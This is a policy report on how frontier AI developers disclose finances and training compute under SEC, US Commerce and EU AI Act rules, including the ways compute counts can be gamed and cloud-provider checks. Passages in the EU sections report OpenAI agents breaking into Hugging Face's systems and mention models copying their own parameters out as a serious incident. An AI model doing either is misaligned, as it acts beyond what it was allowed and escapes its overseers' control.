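
#### The investor's test of importance

These gaps exist mainly because of the legal standard. US courts treat a fact as material if a reasonable investor would very probably consider it important. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) explains that when an event might not happen, courts weigh its probability against its size. An investor wants to know whether Anthropic's computing will earn a return, and can judge that from costs and sales without knowing how many operations went into each model.

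The same test gives too little weight to harm to other people. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing an accident that does $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion. Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, so their expected loss is at most $1 billion, or 0.1% of the company's value. If courts would hold the developer liable for only $50 billion, shareholders' expected loss falls to $50 million, which few investors would care about. The developer might still mention such an accident in its risk factors, but the test gives it little reason to publish the evidence behind the one-in-1,000 estimate.

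Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct. That duty does not change what the SEC requires in a prospectus. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026) describes warnings about harm to people alongside the costs such harm could bring to the company. Securities law encourages companies to present these warnings this way.

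### OpenAI, which is still private

OpenAI remains private as of December 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, wrote in late October that OpenAI was expected to list in 2027 and had filed a draft by June. If it did file, SEC staff may already have accounts that the public has not seen.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Audited for 2025, with quarterly results for 2026 | Unpublished, apart from leaks and fragments in partners' accounts |
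| Largest owners | Stakes and conversion terms as of the listing | Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation as of October 2025 |
| Financing from suppliers | Contracts, with many terms blacked out | Announcements, and some terms in suppliers' filings |
| Computing commitments | $895.4 billion, with minimum payments to three cloud companies | About $1.4 trillion, by its chief executive's account in November 2025 |
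| Executives' share sales | Public within two business days | Unpublished |
| Size of training runs | Apparently nothing | Nothing comparable |

Sam Altman said OpenAI's commitments total $1.4 trillion over about eight years, but he didn't give a schedule of which payments OpenAI must make and which it can cancel. Before October, analysts couldn't make that distinction for Anthropic's announced deals either.

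A company also has to keep reporting after it lists. *SEC Form 4* (Rao, 2026) shows that on November 27, eight days after trading began, Anthropic's finance chief exercised options on 830,000 shares at about $1.30 each and sold the shares for roughly $75 million. OpenAI's executives do not have to publish such sales.

### Making large private companies report

Strauss and colleagues want to change what listed companies report about AI and which companies must report. They start from a 2023 SEC rule on cybersecurity. The rule gives a listed company four business days to report an incident on Form 8-K, the form for urgent news, after the company decides that the incident is material. It also requires the company to describe in its annual report how it manages cybersecurity risks.

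Their AI version would add an item on AI incidents to Form 8-K and give the annual report a section on AI strategy, oversight, risks and dependence on suppliers. SEC guidance would list examples of material incidents, such as systematic model failures, major outages, errors that require remedies for many customers, and the loss of an essential outside model. The SEC would also continue to prosecute companies that exaggerate their use of AI.

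To show why existing rules fall short, they collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings by 1,741 companies from November 2022 to September 2025. About two thirds avoided negative news, and the filings dealt almost exclusively with commercial matters such as partnerships, computing deals and financial results. This does not prove that companies were hiding incidents, since many filings announce a contract or results and would not normally contain bad news. A better test would start from known AI failures at listed companies and check how many led to a filing.

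Strauss and colleagues believe the cybersecurity rule, backed by strong enforcement, has made reports faster and easier to compare. But the company decides whether an incident is material, and that decision may be easier to abuse when the incident involves AI. If a developer's agents broke into another firm's systems, as happened to Hugging Face in July, the developer could conclude that its own shareholders had lost nothing important.

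None of this would apply to OpenAI while it is private, so the same paper calls for reversing the 2012 changes that made it easier to stay private. Restoring the old limit of 500 shareholders of record and counting employees again would probably cover any developer with thousands of staff who own shares. But companies could delay reaching the limit by paying employees in options, which the SEC already let many private companies exclude from the count before 2012. Counting the investors behind each SPV would close a separate gap.

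Disclosure rules could instead depend on a company's size, regardless of how many shareholders it has. In 2022 Senator Jack Reed introduced the Private Markets Transparency and Accountability Act, which would have extended disclosure rules to private companies valued at $700 million or more, as well as those with at least $5 billion in revenue and 5,000 employees. A valuation test would cover a well-funded laboratory with no sales, which New York's revenue test misses. But a private company has a clear valuation only when it sells shares at a fixed price. A developer near the threshold could raise money through notes that convert into shares at the price of a later funding round, and argue in the meantime that it had no valuation.

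#### The case against

Opponents of wider reporting point to its cost. In a 2011 survey, recently listed companies reported average costs of about $2.5 million to go public and $1.5 million a year afterwards. Those sums would be a burden for some companies just above a $700 million threshold but are trivial for OpenAI, so this objection supports setting a high threshold more than having no reporting requirement.

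The commercial objection to disclosure is stronger. Anthropic's suppliers now know that it ran short of capacity in the third quarter and paid well above its usual rates, which may help them charge more next time. Rivals can see its margins and when some of its contracts can end. The SEC's rule on redacting contract terms gives some protection, but it does not let a company withhold its quarterly loss.

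Opponents also argue that investors in private companies can protect themselves. Capital Group, Fidelity and Blackstone all took part in Anthropic's May round, and each can demand accounts before investing. Amazon and Google tied some of their money to milestones. But bargaining works only when the company needs the investor. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, raised nearly $2 billion from well-known funds that did not get a board seat. Even when an investor bargains well, only that investor gets the information. A pension fund that has lent to the developer's landlord gets none of it, and neither does a regulator trying to add up the landlord's debts. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time its accounts became public.

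The SEC's current leadership wants lighter rules. In 2025 President Trump proposed that listed companies report twice a year instead of every quarter. SEC chair Paul Atkins argues that companies should disclose only what is material. Strauss and colleagues accept that principle but argue that it justifies more disclosure because AI has become important to investors.

Congress would have to restore the 500-shareholder limit, because it raised the limit by statute. The SEC could act on SPVs without Congress, since the law lets it define what "held of record" means. But it has just proposed to exempt nearly half of private fund advisers from Form PF, so it is unlikely to use that power soon.

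## Reports on training runs in the United States and the EU

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden ordered the Commerce Department to make the developers of the most powerful AI models report what they were training. President Donald Trump revoked the order less than 15 months later, before the department had finished a rule requiring regular reports. EU law imposes a similar duty with a threshold one-tenth as high, and the EU has been able to fine companies that ignore this duty since August 2, 2026.

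### The American order and its legal basis

Biden's Executive Order 14110 was aimed at "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that could do serious harm, for instance by helping amateurs make biological weapons or by evading human control. Because a model's abilities are hard to predict, the order used the size of the training run as a stand-in for them, with a threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also covered anyone who owned a very large computing cluster, whether or not they trained models on it.

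The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from companies to study whether American industry can support national defence. In the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the department explained that makers of aircraft and missile launchers already use AI, so the government needs to know which companies are developing advanced models and whether it should encourage more of them. The department said the government also needs to know whether the models are reliable enough for military products, how well developers protect them from attack, and what an adversary could do with them.

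This legal basis let Biden require the reports without a vote in Congress. It also gave companies strong confidentiality, because the Act forbids officials to publish what they collect unless the president finds that secrecy would harm national defence. A company could have challenged the requirement by arguing that permanent quarterly reports on safety tests go well beyond a study of industrial capacity, but no court ruled on the point.

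### The quarterly reports Commerce proposed

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, proposed a two-step reporting process. By the 15th of January, April, July and October, a company would email the bureau if it had carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquired a large computing cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them.

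Under the US Department of Commerce's proposal, the questions sent to a company had to cover its current and planned training, who owned and held the finished model's parameters, how the company protected them, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. The company would have 14 days to correct an incomplete answer. A company with no more reportable activity would have to confirm this for seven more quarters. Failure to report could bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison, according to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024).

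Leaving the details to a questionnaire would have let the bureau change its questions as the technology changed, but it also meant that the rule itself guaranteed very little. The rule did not expressly require a developer to state how many operations a run had used, although the bureau could have asked.

The proposal set the threshold for clusters at a theoretical maximum of more than 10^20 operations per second, on machines joined by networking faster than 300 gigabits per second. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations per second at the precision commonly used for training, so the threshold corresponds to roughly 101,000 of them. At full speed, such a cluster would complete 10^26 operations in under 12 days. Training rarely runs at much more than 40% of the theoretical speed, so 29 days is more realistic. Mayer Brown points out that the original order had set the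 networking speed at 100 gigabits per second, so the proposal would have covered fewer clusters. Two halls of 60,000 chips each, joined by slower links, would have counted as two clusters, and the owner would not have had to report either.

The bureau thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the limits at the time, and that all or nearly all models then in use fell below the 10^26 threshold. It expected the new respondents to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, which is very little for businesses of this size.

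### What companies filed, and what is left

On January 26, 2024, before proposing its rule, the bureau sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* says that major developers and providers of computing power had sent in their first responses by the time the bureau proposed the rule in September. The bureau does not seem to have published the number of responses or anything it learned from them, so nobody outside the government can calculate a compliance rate. No public decision is known to have relied on the answers.

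The policy tracker AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) recorded the proposal as still unfinished in November 2024. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and the rule does not appear to have taken effect. If Congress keeps renewing the Act, a later president could use it to order another survey without new legislation.

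As of December 2026, no federal rule appears to require an American developer to report a training run as such. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed in August 2024 to let a Commerce Department institute test their models before release. State laws use the threshold of 10^26 operations to define which companies they cover, but do not require advance notice of each run.

### The EU's two-week notice

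The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sorts models mostly by training compute. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is probably "general-purpose" if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. A chess program trained with 10^24 operations does not qualify, because it can do only one thing. The guidelines do not bind companies, but the Commission will follow them when it enforces the Act.

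The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and treats it as a systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will. Developers reserve their chips months ahead, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total number of operations before the main training run begins. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must keep tracking the total and notify the Commission if it is going to exceed the threshold.

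The notice gives the estimated number of operations to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describes how the developer made the estimate. The Commission's guidelines do not require the notice to include the location of the chips, the dates of the run or the planned safety tests.

A developer can argue in the notice that its model is an exception. It would normally submit test results, or forecasts of them, showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Safeguards do not help its case, because the Commission considers a dangerous model dangerous even if its safeguards are good. The developer must meet all the duties while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end, but the developer must notify again if the facts change substantially. The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, or one that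 a developer failed to report. If the Commission designated a model because of its abilities or impact, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

Regulators can request far more than the notice contains. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists technical documents on the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption, which the developer must keep up to date and hand over on request. Developers of systemic-risk models must also test them, protect them against theft, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission counts a model copying its own parameters out of the developer's systems as a serious incident.

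### Enforcement since August 2026

The duty to notify began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not punish violations for the first year. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models, require changes and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, while a well-funded laboratory with no sales could be fined at most €15 million. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

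Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) said the new powers made Brussels the world's top AI regulator. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in Europe, found the office very cooperative until August but says it now expects companies to have their documents ready. Zhang (2026) writes in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野*, a Chinese legal commentary, that more than 30 companies reportedly received requests,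 including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Commission has not published the full list of recipients.

On September 11 Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). He was answering a question about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. The Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU. It does not appear to have fined anyone or withdrawn a model under these rules.

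The Commission also does not seem to have published how many notices it has received. *Article 52*, the European Commission's online copy of the provision, requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but no such list appears to be public. With that list, outsiders could estimate the compute of well-known models and check whether any were missing, much as researchers in Oxford look for missing trial results.

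One complaint suggests that the notices had not given the EU much warning. According to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. The break-in happened a few weeks before the enforcement powers began, so his criticism applies more to the first year than to the present system.

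### How to count the operations

Most estimates of training compute start from a simple formula. To process one token of text, a language model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more. The total is therefore roughly

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The developer would have to notify the Commission, but the model would be well below the American threshold of 10^26. To reach that threshold, the developer would have to train it on about 42 trillion tokens.

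Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula should include only those active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only active parameters gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the EU threshold, while counting all of them would give 6.0 × 10^25, six times the threshold. The Commission's guidelines give the simple formula only for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token, so developers of other models have to count the operations in each pass through the model.

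A developer can also calculate the number of operations from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For example, 16,000 H100 chips running for 66 days at 40% of top speed would perform about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, the same as in training the 400-billion-parameter model. Outsiders can check this method more easily, using bills and chip records, but the share of top speed achieved is hard for them to see. If the developer reported 30% instead of 40%, the total would fall to 2.7 × 10^25.

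The Commission accepts either method as long as the developer honestly believes the estimate is within 30%. That margin is reasonable for a forecast, but a developer that estimated 9.9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold, would not have to notify even though the true figure could be nearly 1.29 × 10^25. The definition of an operation can matter even more. Chips often perform a multiplication and an addition in one step, and the Commerce proposal specified that each such step counts as two operations. Without that rule, a company could have halved its total by counting each step as one.

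### What the count leaves out

The formula works well for the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now do much more, and each addition raises a question about what to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles intended to make the total hard to manipulate. The main one is to count everything a developer spends on a project, including work that did not end up in the finished model. The EU's guidelines start from the narrower idea that a developer should count the compute that contributed to the model's abilities.

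| Activity | EU guidelines | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Count the model's own training; leave out separate models that score its answers | Count all of it |
| Computer-generated training data | Count private data, including discarded samples; leave out public data | Count it, unless someone else released it free |
| Training a larger model to teach a smaller one | Leave it out | Count it |
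| Rejected versions and failed experiments | Leave out failed experiments; unclear for rejected versions | Count those that were part of the project |
| Safety tests | Leave them out | Leave them out if they add no abilities, with a justification that an auditor can check |
| Further training by another company | That company takes on the duties if it uses over a third of the original compute | Lawmakers may want a separate threshold |
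| Work shared among several companies | Usually the coordinator is responsible | Treat formal partners as one developer |

#### Reinforcement learning and generated data

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers to a problem and learns from the ones that score well. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens, which takes 7.2 × 10^24 operations and requires no notice. The model then writes 5 trillion tokens of practice answers and learns from all of them. Each token takes two operations per parameter to write and six to learn from, so this stage adds 4 × 10^24 operations. That brings the total to 1.12 × 10^25, so the developer has to notify the Commission, perhaps months after the main run ended.

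A developer that applied the formula only to the first stage would miss this. In its text, the Commission tells developers to count private synthetic data (training material that a model has generated), including samples they discard, though it does not mention practice answers by name. If a model writes 100 answers and the developer keeps the best ten, all 100 count.

Public synthetic data is exempt because developers often can't distinguish it from other text on the internet. The exemption also covers data that the developer published itself, so a company could release a huge generated data set and train on it the same day without the data adding anything to the count. Casper and colleagues would close this gap by counting any such data the developer had released recently, for instance in the previous six months, and would apply the same rule to partly trained models.

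#### Distillation and discarded versions

Distillation, in which a small model is trained on the output of a larger one, is probably the most serious gap. A developer could use about 2 × 10^26 operations to train a "teacher" with a trillion active parameters and keep it for internal use. Generating a trillion tokens of training data with the teacher would take 2 × 10^24 operations. Training a "student" with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including the teacher's, would take another 6 × 10^24. The student's official total would be 8 × 10^24, so the developer could sell it in Europe without a notice, although much of its ability would come from a training run 25 times as large. The Commission could still designate the student if it noticed how capable the model was.

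Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3 as a real case. DeepSeek's reported cost for V3 excluded the cost of R1, the model from which V3 had learned some of its reasoning through distillation. The example concerns reported cost rather than a legal threshold, and there is no public evidence yet that a developer has used distillation to avoid a filing.

It is less clear whether compute spent on discarded models counts. A developer might train ten versions of a model and release the best. By analogy with the 100 practice answers, the other nine should count, since the developer needed them to find the best one. But the EU guidelines also exempt compute that helps only by teaching the staff something, and a developer could describe the nine rejected versions that way. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends leaving discarded versions out, which Casper and colleagues call a loophole.

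Which count is better probably depends on what the regulator wants to know. The narrow count is the better guide to one model's abilities, because a laboratory that fails nine times before succeeding does not end up with a more dangerous model than one that succeeds at the first attempt. The broad count is better for judging the size of a developer's whole effort, and it is much harder to manipulate. A developer that had to itemise its total, as Casper and colleagues recommend, could report both with little extra work. The EU notice calls for a single number and a description of the method.

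#### Fine-tuning and shared work

When a developer fine-tunes its own model, training it further for particular tasks, the EU adds the compute used to the model's total. Another company that fine-tunes the model takes on the developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that is 1.2 × 10^25 operations. If four companies in turn each added 10^25, they would more than double the training, and none would have to notify the Commission. The Commission admits that few companies reach the one-third mark today. Casper and colleagues note that modest further training can change a capable model's behaviour substantially, so compute may be a particularly weak guide to the effects of fine-tuning.

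The Commerce proposal applied its limit to "any AI model training run" and did not add successive runs together. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations for the first stage and 5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning could have argued that it had done two runs, each below the limit. The EU prevents this by counting operations cumulatively. California's law also adds later training to the total, according to Zhang.

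Companies can also split the work. If a group of companies jointly develops a model, the Commission usually holds the coordinator responsible but decides case by case. Casper and colleagues would treat all the formal partners as one developer, so that one partner could not train a model halfway and pass it to another to finish.

They also want separate triggers for compute and cost, either of which would be enough to require a report. Paying experts to write training examples is expensive but uses almost no compute, while generating examples by machine costs little but uses a lot of compute. A developer could stay below one limit by choosing the right mixture, but would find it harder to stay below both.

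### Before training, during it or at release

The timing of a report can matter as much as the method of counting. Suppose a developer plans a run of 2 × 10^26 operations at a steady pace from June 1 to October 1, 2027. It starts using the model internally in October and selling it on February 1, 2028.

| When the report is due | When the authority would learn of the run |
|---|---|
| Quarterly, looking six months ahead (the Commerce proposal) | January 15, 2027, if the developer had planned the run by then |
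| Two weeks after the developer makes its estimate, here on May 15 (the EU guidelines) | May 29, 2027 |
| Two weeks after training passes 10^25 | June 21, 2027 |
| Two weeks after training passes 10^26 | August 15, 2027 |
| At release | February 1, 2028 |

An early report gives an authority time to ask about security and testing before the developer has spent most of the money, but it is less accurate and more useful to competitors if it leaks. A report at release can be much fuller, because the developer then knows the true total and has its test results. It is better to require both reports, as clinical trial registration does.

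Reporting only at release is not enough, because leading laboratories now hold stronger models than they sell and use them for their own research. Zhang says safety experts who investigated the Hugging Face break-in found that OpenAI's staff had noticed unusual communications during internal tests in May but let the training continue. A rule that applied only at release would not have required OpenAI to report anything to regulators at that stage.

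It is unclear whether the EU's rule covers models that have not yet been released. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". Zhang argues that this leaves a structural gap, since the most dangerous moment may come while a model is still in testing. The Commission reads the Act more broadly, holding that a model's lifecycle begins with the main training run. It also holds that a developer can place a model on the market without selling it, by using it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others.

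The Commission's reading is workable for a model that a developer intends to sell in Europe, and the developer has little reason to resist a short confidential notice. Zhang's reading seems stronger for a model that the developer intends to use only internally. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the cases in between, such as an internal model that writes most of the code for a chatbot sold in Europe. American states have a similar problem. Illinois lists development as well as release among the activities it regulates, Zhang notes, but the main disclosures are still due at deployment.

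### How much the total tells a regulator

Critics of compute thresholds have good evidence that training compute is only a rough guide to danger. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods were halving the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a 10^26 model two years later with about 1.25 × 10^25 operations, far below the American threshold. A model can also gain abilities after training, when users give it tools or more time to work on a problem. Two models of the same size may differ greatly in risk if one has learned mostly from virology papers. The Commission itself calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

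Using the total number of operations as a legal trigger may make it an even less reliable indicator. Casper and colleagues quote the economist Jón Danielsson's warning that "any statistical relationship will break down when used for policy purposes." If reaching 10^25 operations triggers a burdensome notice, developers have a reason to find methods that use fewer operations, or that use them in ways that do not count toward the total.

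The argument for using compute is that regulators have no better measure before a training run starts. They can't test for dangerous abilities until there is a model, or collect incident reports until an incident has occurred. A developer knows roughly how many operations a run will use before it starts, and others can check the figure against chips, electricity and the records of companies that rent out computing power. Few developers can afford the largest runs, so a high threshold also exempts nearly everyone else. Casper and colleagues accept this argument, although they list many ways to manipulate the total.

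Much of the disagreement over compute thresholds stems from what happens when a developer exceeds one. The Treasury used them to decide which Chinese developers Americans could not fund, where an error in either direction had serious consequences, and it now wants to drop them. A threshold that only triggers a notice wastes a few hours of a developer's time if it covers a harmless model. Missing a dangerous model may still cause serious harm, so the rule also needs a way to cover efficient models that fall below the threshold. In the EU, the Commission can designate such models. Under the Commerce proposal, the department could only change the thresholds.

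At DeepSeek's price, reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations costs about $17 million, so more and more developers can cross it, and each notice may include an argument that 36 people have to help assess. The Commission can raise the threshold without a new law. It can also accept that a model is no longer among the most advanced, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the leading models of the day. But a model that could help someone make a weapon can still do so after more capable models are released.

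## Reports from companies that sell or rent computing power

When a developer tells the European Commission how many operations a training run took, the Commission mostly has to rely on the developer's figure. The cloud company that rented out the chips has a separate record because it billed the developer. A developer that wanted to hide a large run would need the cloud company to stay silent, or would have to split its purchases so that no single seller knew the total. Before Anthropic listed its shares, analysts relied on its suppliers' documents to count its computing purchases.

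Suppliers of computing power are not always independent of the developers they report on. Amazon and Google both supply Anthropic and own shares in it, so they could lose money if a regulator stopped one of its training runs. Their records are still worth having, because a false report would then require both the developer and the supplier to lie.

### Bank checks as a model

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that cloud companies copy the checks banks make on their customers. A US bank must identify each customer and the people who own it, assess how risky the customer is, monitor the account and report suspicious activity to FinCEN.

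From 1972 to 1985, regulators did not enforce the reporting rules for banks, and few banks complied. Then a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers split their money between days or accounts, which is called structuring. Congress later made structuring a crime.

The Commerce Department proposed a version of these checks for cloud companies on January 29, 2024. The rule would have required US companies that rent out servers to identify their foreign customers and to report any transaction with a foreigner that could result in a large AI model with abilities useful for malicious hacking (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2024). Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) adds that foreign resellers would have had the same duties,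 and that the Commerce Secretary could have restricted customers from particular countries. Providers would have had a year after the final rule to set up their identification programmes (Mondaq, 2024).

The proposal left the technical definition of a "large" model for the Secretary to publish later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*. Wilson Sonsini pointed out that the cloud company would then have had to work out whether a customer might be training such a model. The reports would not have covered American developers, who train most of the largest models.

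The department does not appear to have finished the rule or formally withdrawn it. The duty to report training runs came from Executive Order 14110, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The duty to identify customers came from an older order, which Trump signed in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers anonymously. A future Commerce Secretary could therefore revive the duty to identify customers more easily than the duty to report training runs.

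### What a cloud company can see

Egan and Heim's proposal would also cover American customers, but only the very largest. They suggested an initial threshold equal to the amount of computing used to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4, which they estimated cost about $50 million. The cloud company would identify the customer's directors and beneficial owners, ask in general terms what the computing was for, and look into any customer that rented it out to others. It would also monitor for use that did not fit the stated purpose and report customers that matched a "high-risk" profile written by the government.

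Egan and Heim suggested treating an unclear source of a customer's capital as a warning sign. The customer might then have to explain the source or lose access to the chips. This could reach money that no fund report or ownership registry covers. The rest of the ownership check is weaker because it uses the same 25% threshold as most company registries. Egan and Heim also expected cloud companies to check customers' answers against government registries, but FinCEN's registry no longer covers American companies.

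*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies check developers' own reports. A developer would tell its cloud company what it was training and how much computing that took. The cloud company would compare this with its records and report any mismatch to the authority. It could also refuse to start a very large job until the developer proved that it had notified the government. The cloud company would keep most of the detailed records to itself unless an investigator needed them.

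The table gives their view of what was technically possible in 2024.

| Question | Can the cloud company answer it? |
|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | Probably, if it checks its largest customers rigorously |
| How many chips did the customer use, and for how long? | Yes, from its billing records |
| How many operations did a large job take? | Yes, as an estimate |
| Was a large job training a model or answering users? | Probably |
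| What data went into the model, and did the developer run a particular safety test? | No, unless it looks at the customer's code and data |

A cloud company can often tell training a model from serving users without reading any code. In a conventional training run, thousands of chips work on one problem, exchange data constantly and stay busy day and night. Serving users involves many small groups of chips, and demand usually falls at night. Reinforcement learning blurs the difference because the model spends much of its time generating practice answers, which looks a lot like serving users. Developers could also try to disguise one kind of work as the other, which Heim and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

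Some cloud companies sell "confidential computing", which encrypts a job so that even the owner of the machine cannot read it. Egan and Heim treat this as an obstacle to checking what customers do. Heim and colleagues hope the same technology could eventually let a developer prove a fact about a job, such as which tests it ran, while keeping the rest secret.

### From chip-hours to a training run

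Suppose a developer rents 50,000 chips. Each can perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100, and achieves 40% of that in practice. Together they perform

50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2 × 10^19 operations a second.

A day has 86,400 seconds, so the chips perform about 1.7 × 10^24 operations a day and reach 10^26 in about 58 days. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour. Each chip-hour here delivers 1.44 × 10^18 operations, so they would bill a run of 10^26 operations as about 69 million chip-hours.

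The same calculation puts a ceiling on what a customer could have trained.

| Seller's record | Operations at 40% use | Operations at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips rented for 90 days | 3.1 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^25 |
| 50,000 chips rented for 90 days | 1.6 × 10^26 | 3.9 × 10^26 |
| 50,000 chips sold a year ago | 6.3 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^27 |

Unless it trained with less precise, 8-bit numbers, the customer in the first row could not have trained a model with 10^26 operations on those chips, however well it used them, so an authority could leave it alone. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which DeepSeek used for much of V3's training. A careful authority would double the ceilings for a developer that might have done the same, which would make the first customer a borderline case.

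The bill for the customer in the second row does not show how much of the computing power went to training. Suppose this developer reports a single run of 6 × 10^25 operations, which would take about 35 days. It might have spent the other 55 days serving users, or it might have trained for 80 days, used 1.4 × 10^26 operations and reported less than half of them. The bill would be the same in both cases. The cloud company's usage records could probably distinguish them, since 80 days of steady work on one big cluster looks different from 55 days of answering users' questions. An authority that had only the developer's report would not know there was anything to investigate.

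Serving models to users is too large a share of computing work to ignore. Anthropic's accounts suggest that it accounted for up to about a quarter of the company's computing costs in the first half of 2026, and the share could easily be higher at a developer with more users and less research.

Sales records give the loosest upper limit on how much computing a buyer has done. A chip maker knows how many chips it delivered but not how many hours they ran, so the limit rises every day the buyer owns them. After a year, a buyer of 50,000 chips could have completed anywhere from zero to six runs of 10^26 operations. Sales records are more useful as early warning of a large run.

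### Export licences and the November rule

American chip sellers now have to collect information about buyers mainly because of export controls. Since January, a Commerce rule in the Federal Register (2026) has let companies apply to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, and applications are decided case by case. The applicant must list remote users who are based in China or seven other countries, or who have a parent company there. It must also certify that the buyer will screen its own customers and that the product's sales to China and Macau will not exceed half of its US sales. An independent American laboratory tests a sample of the chips, but the rule doesn't require an independent check of the claims about users.

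Chinese companies can also buy or rent chips abroad. At the end of May, the department confirmed that a seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is in China, even if the company itself is elsewhere. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese firms may have been able to buy such chips without licences for the previous 18 months, although Trump administration officials disputed that there was a gap.

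Renting out computing power was plainly legal until recently. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the US Commerce Department had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network is not an export. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, narrows that position. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that will provide a "significant" volume of computing to restricted customers. These are companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and their subsidiaries. A data centre abroad also needs a licence if it later takes on such customers.

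Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H200 has about 15,800 units, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. At 40% use, 760 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, but they could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run in about four months. The rule therefore covers far smaller customers than the US laws on frontier developers do. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers.

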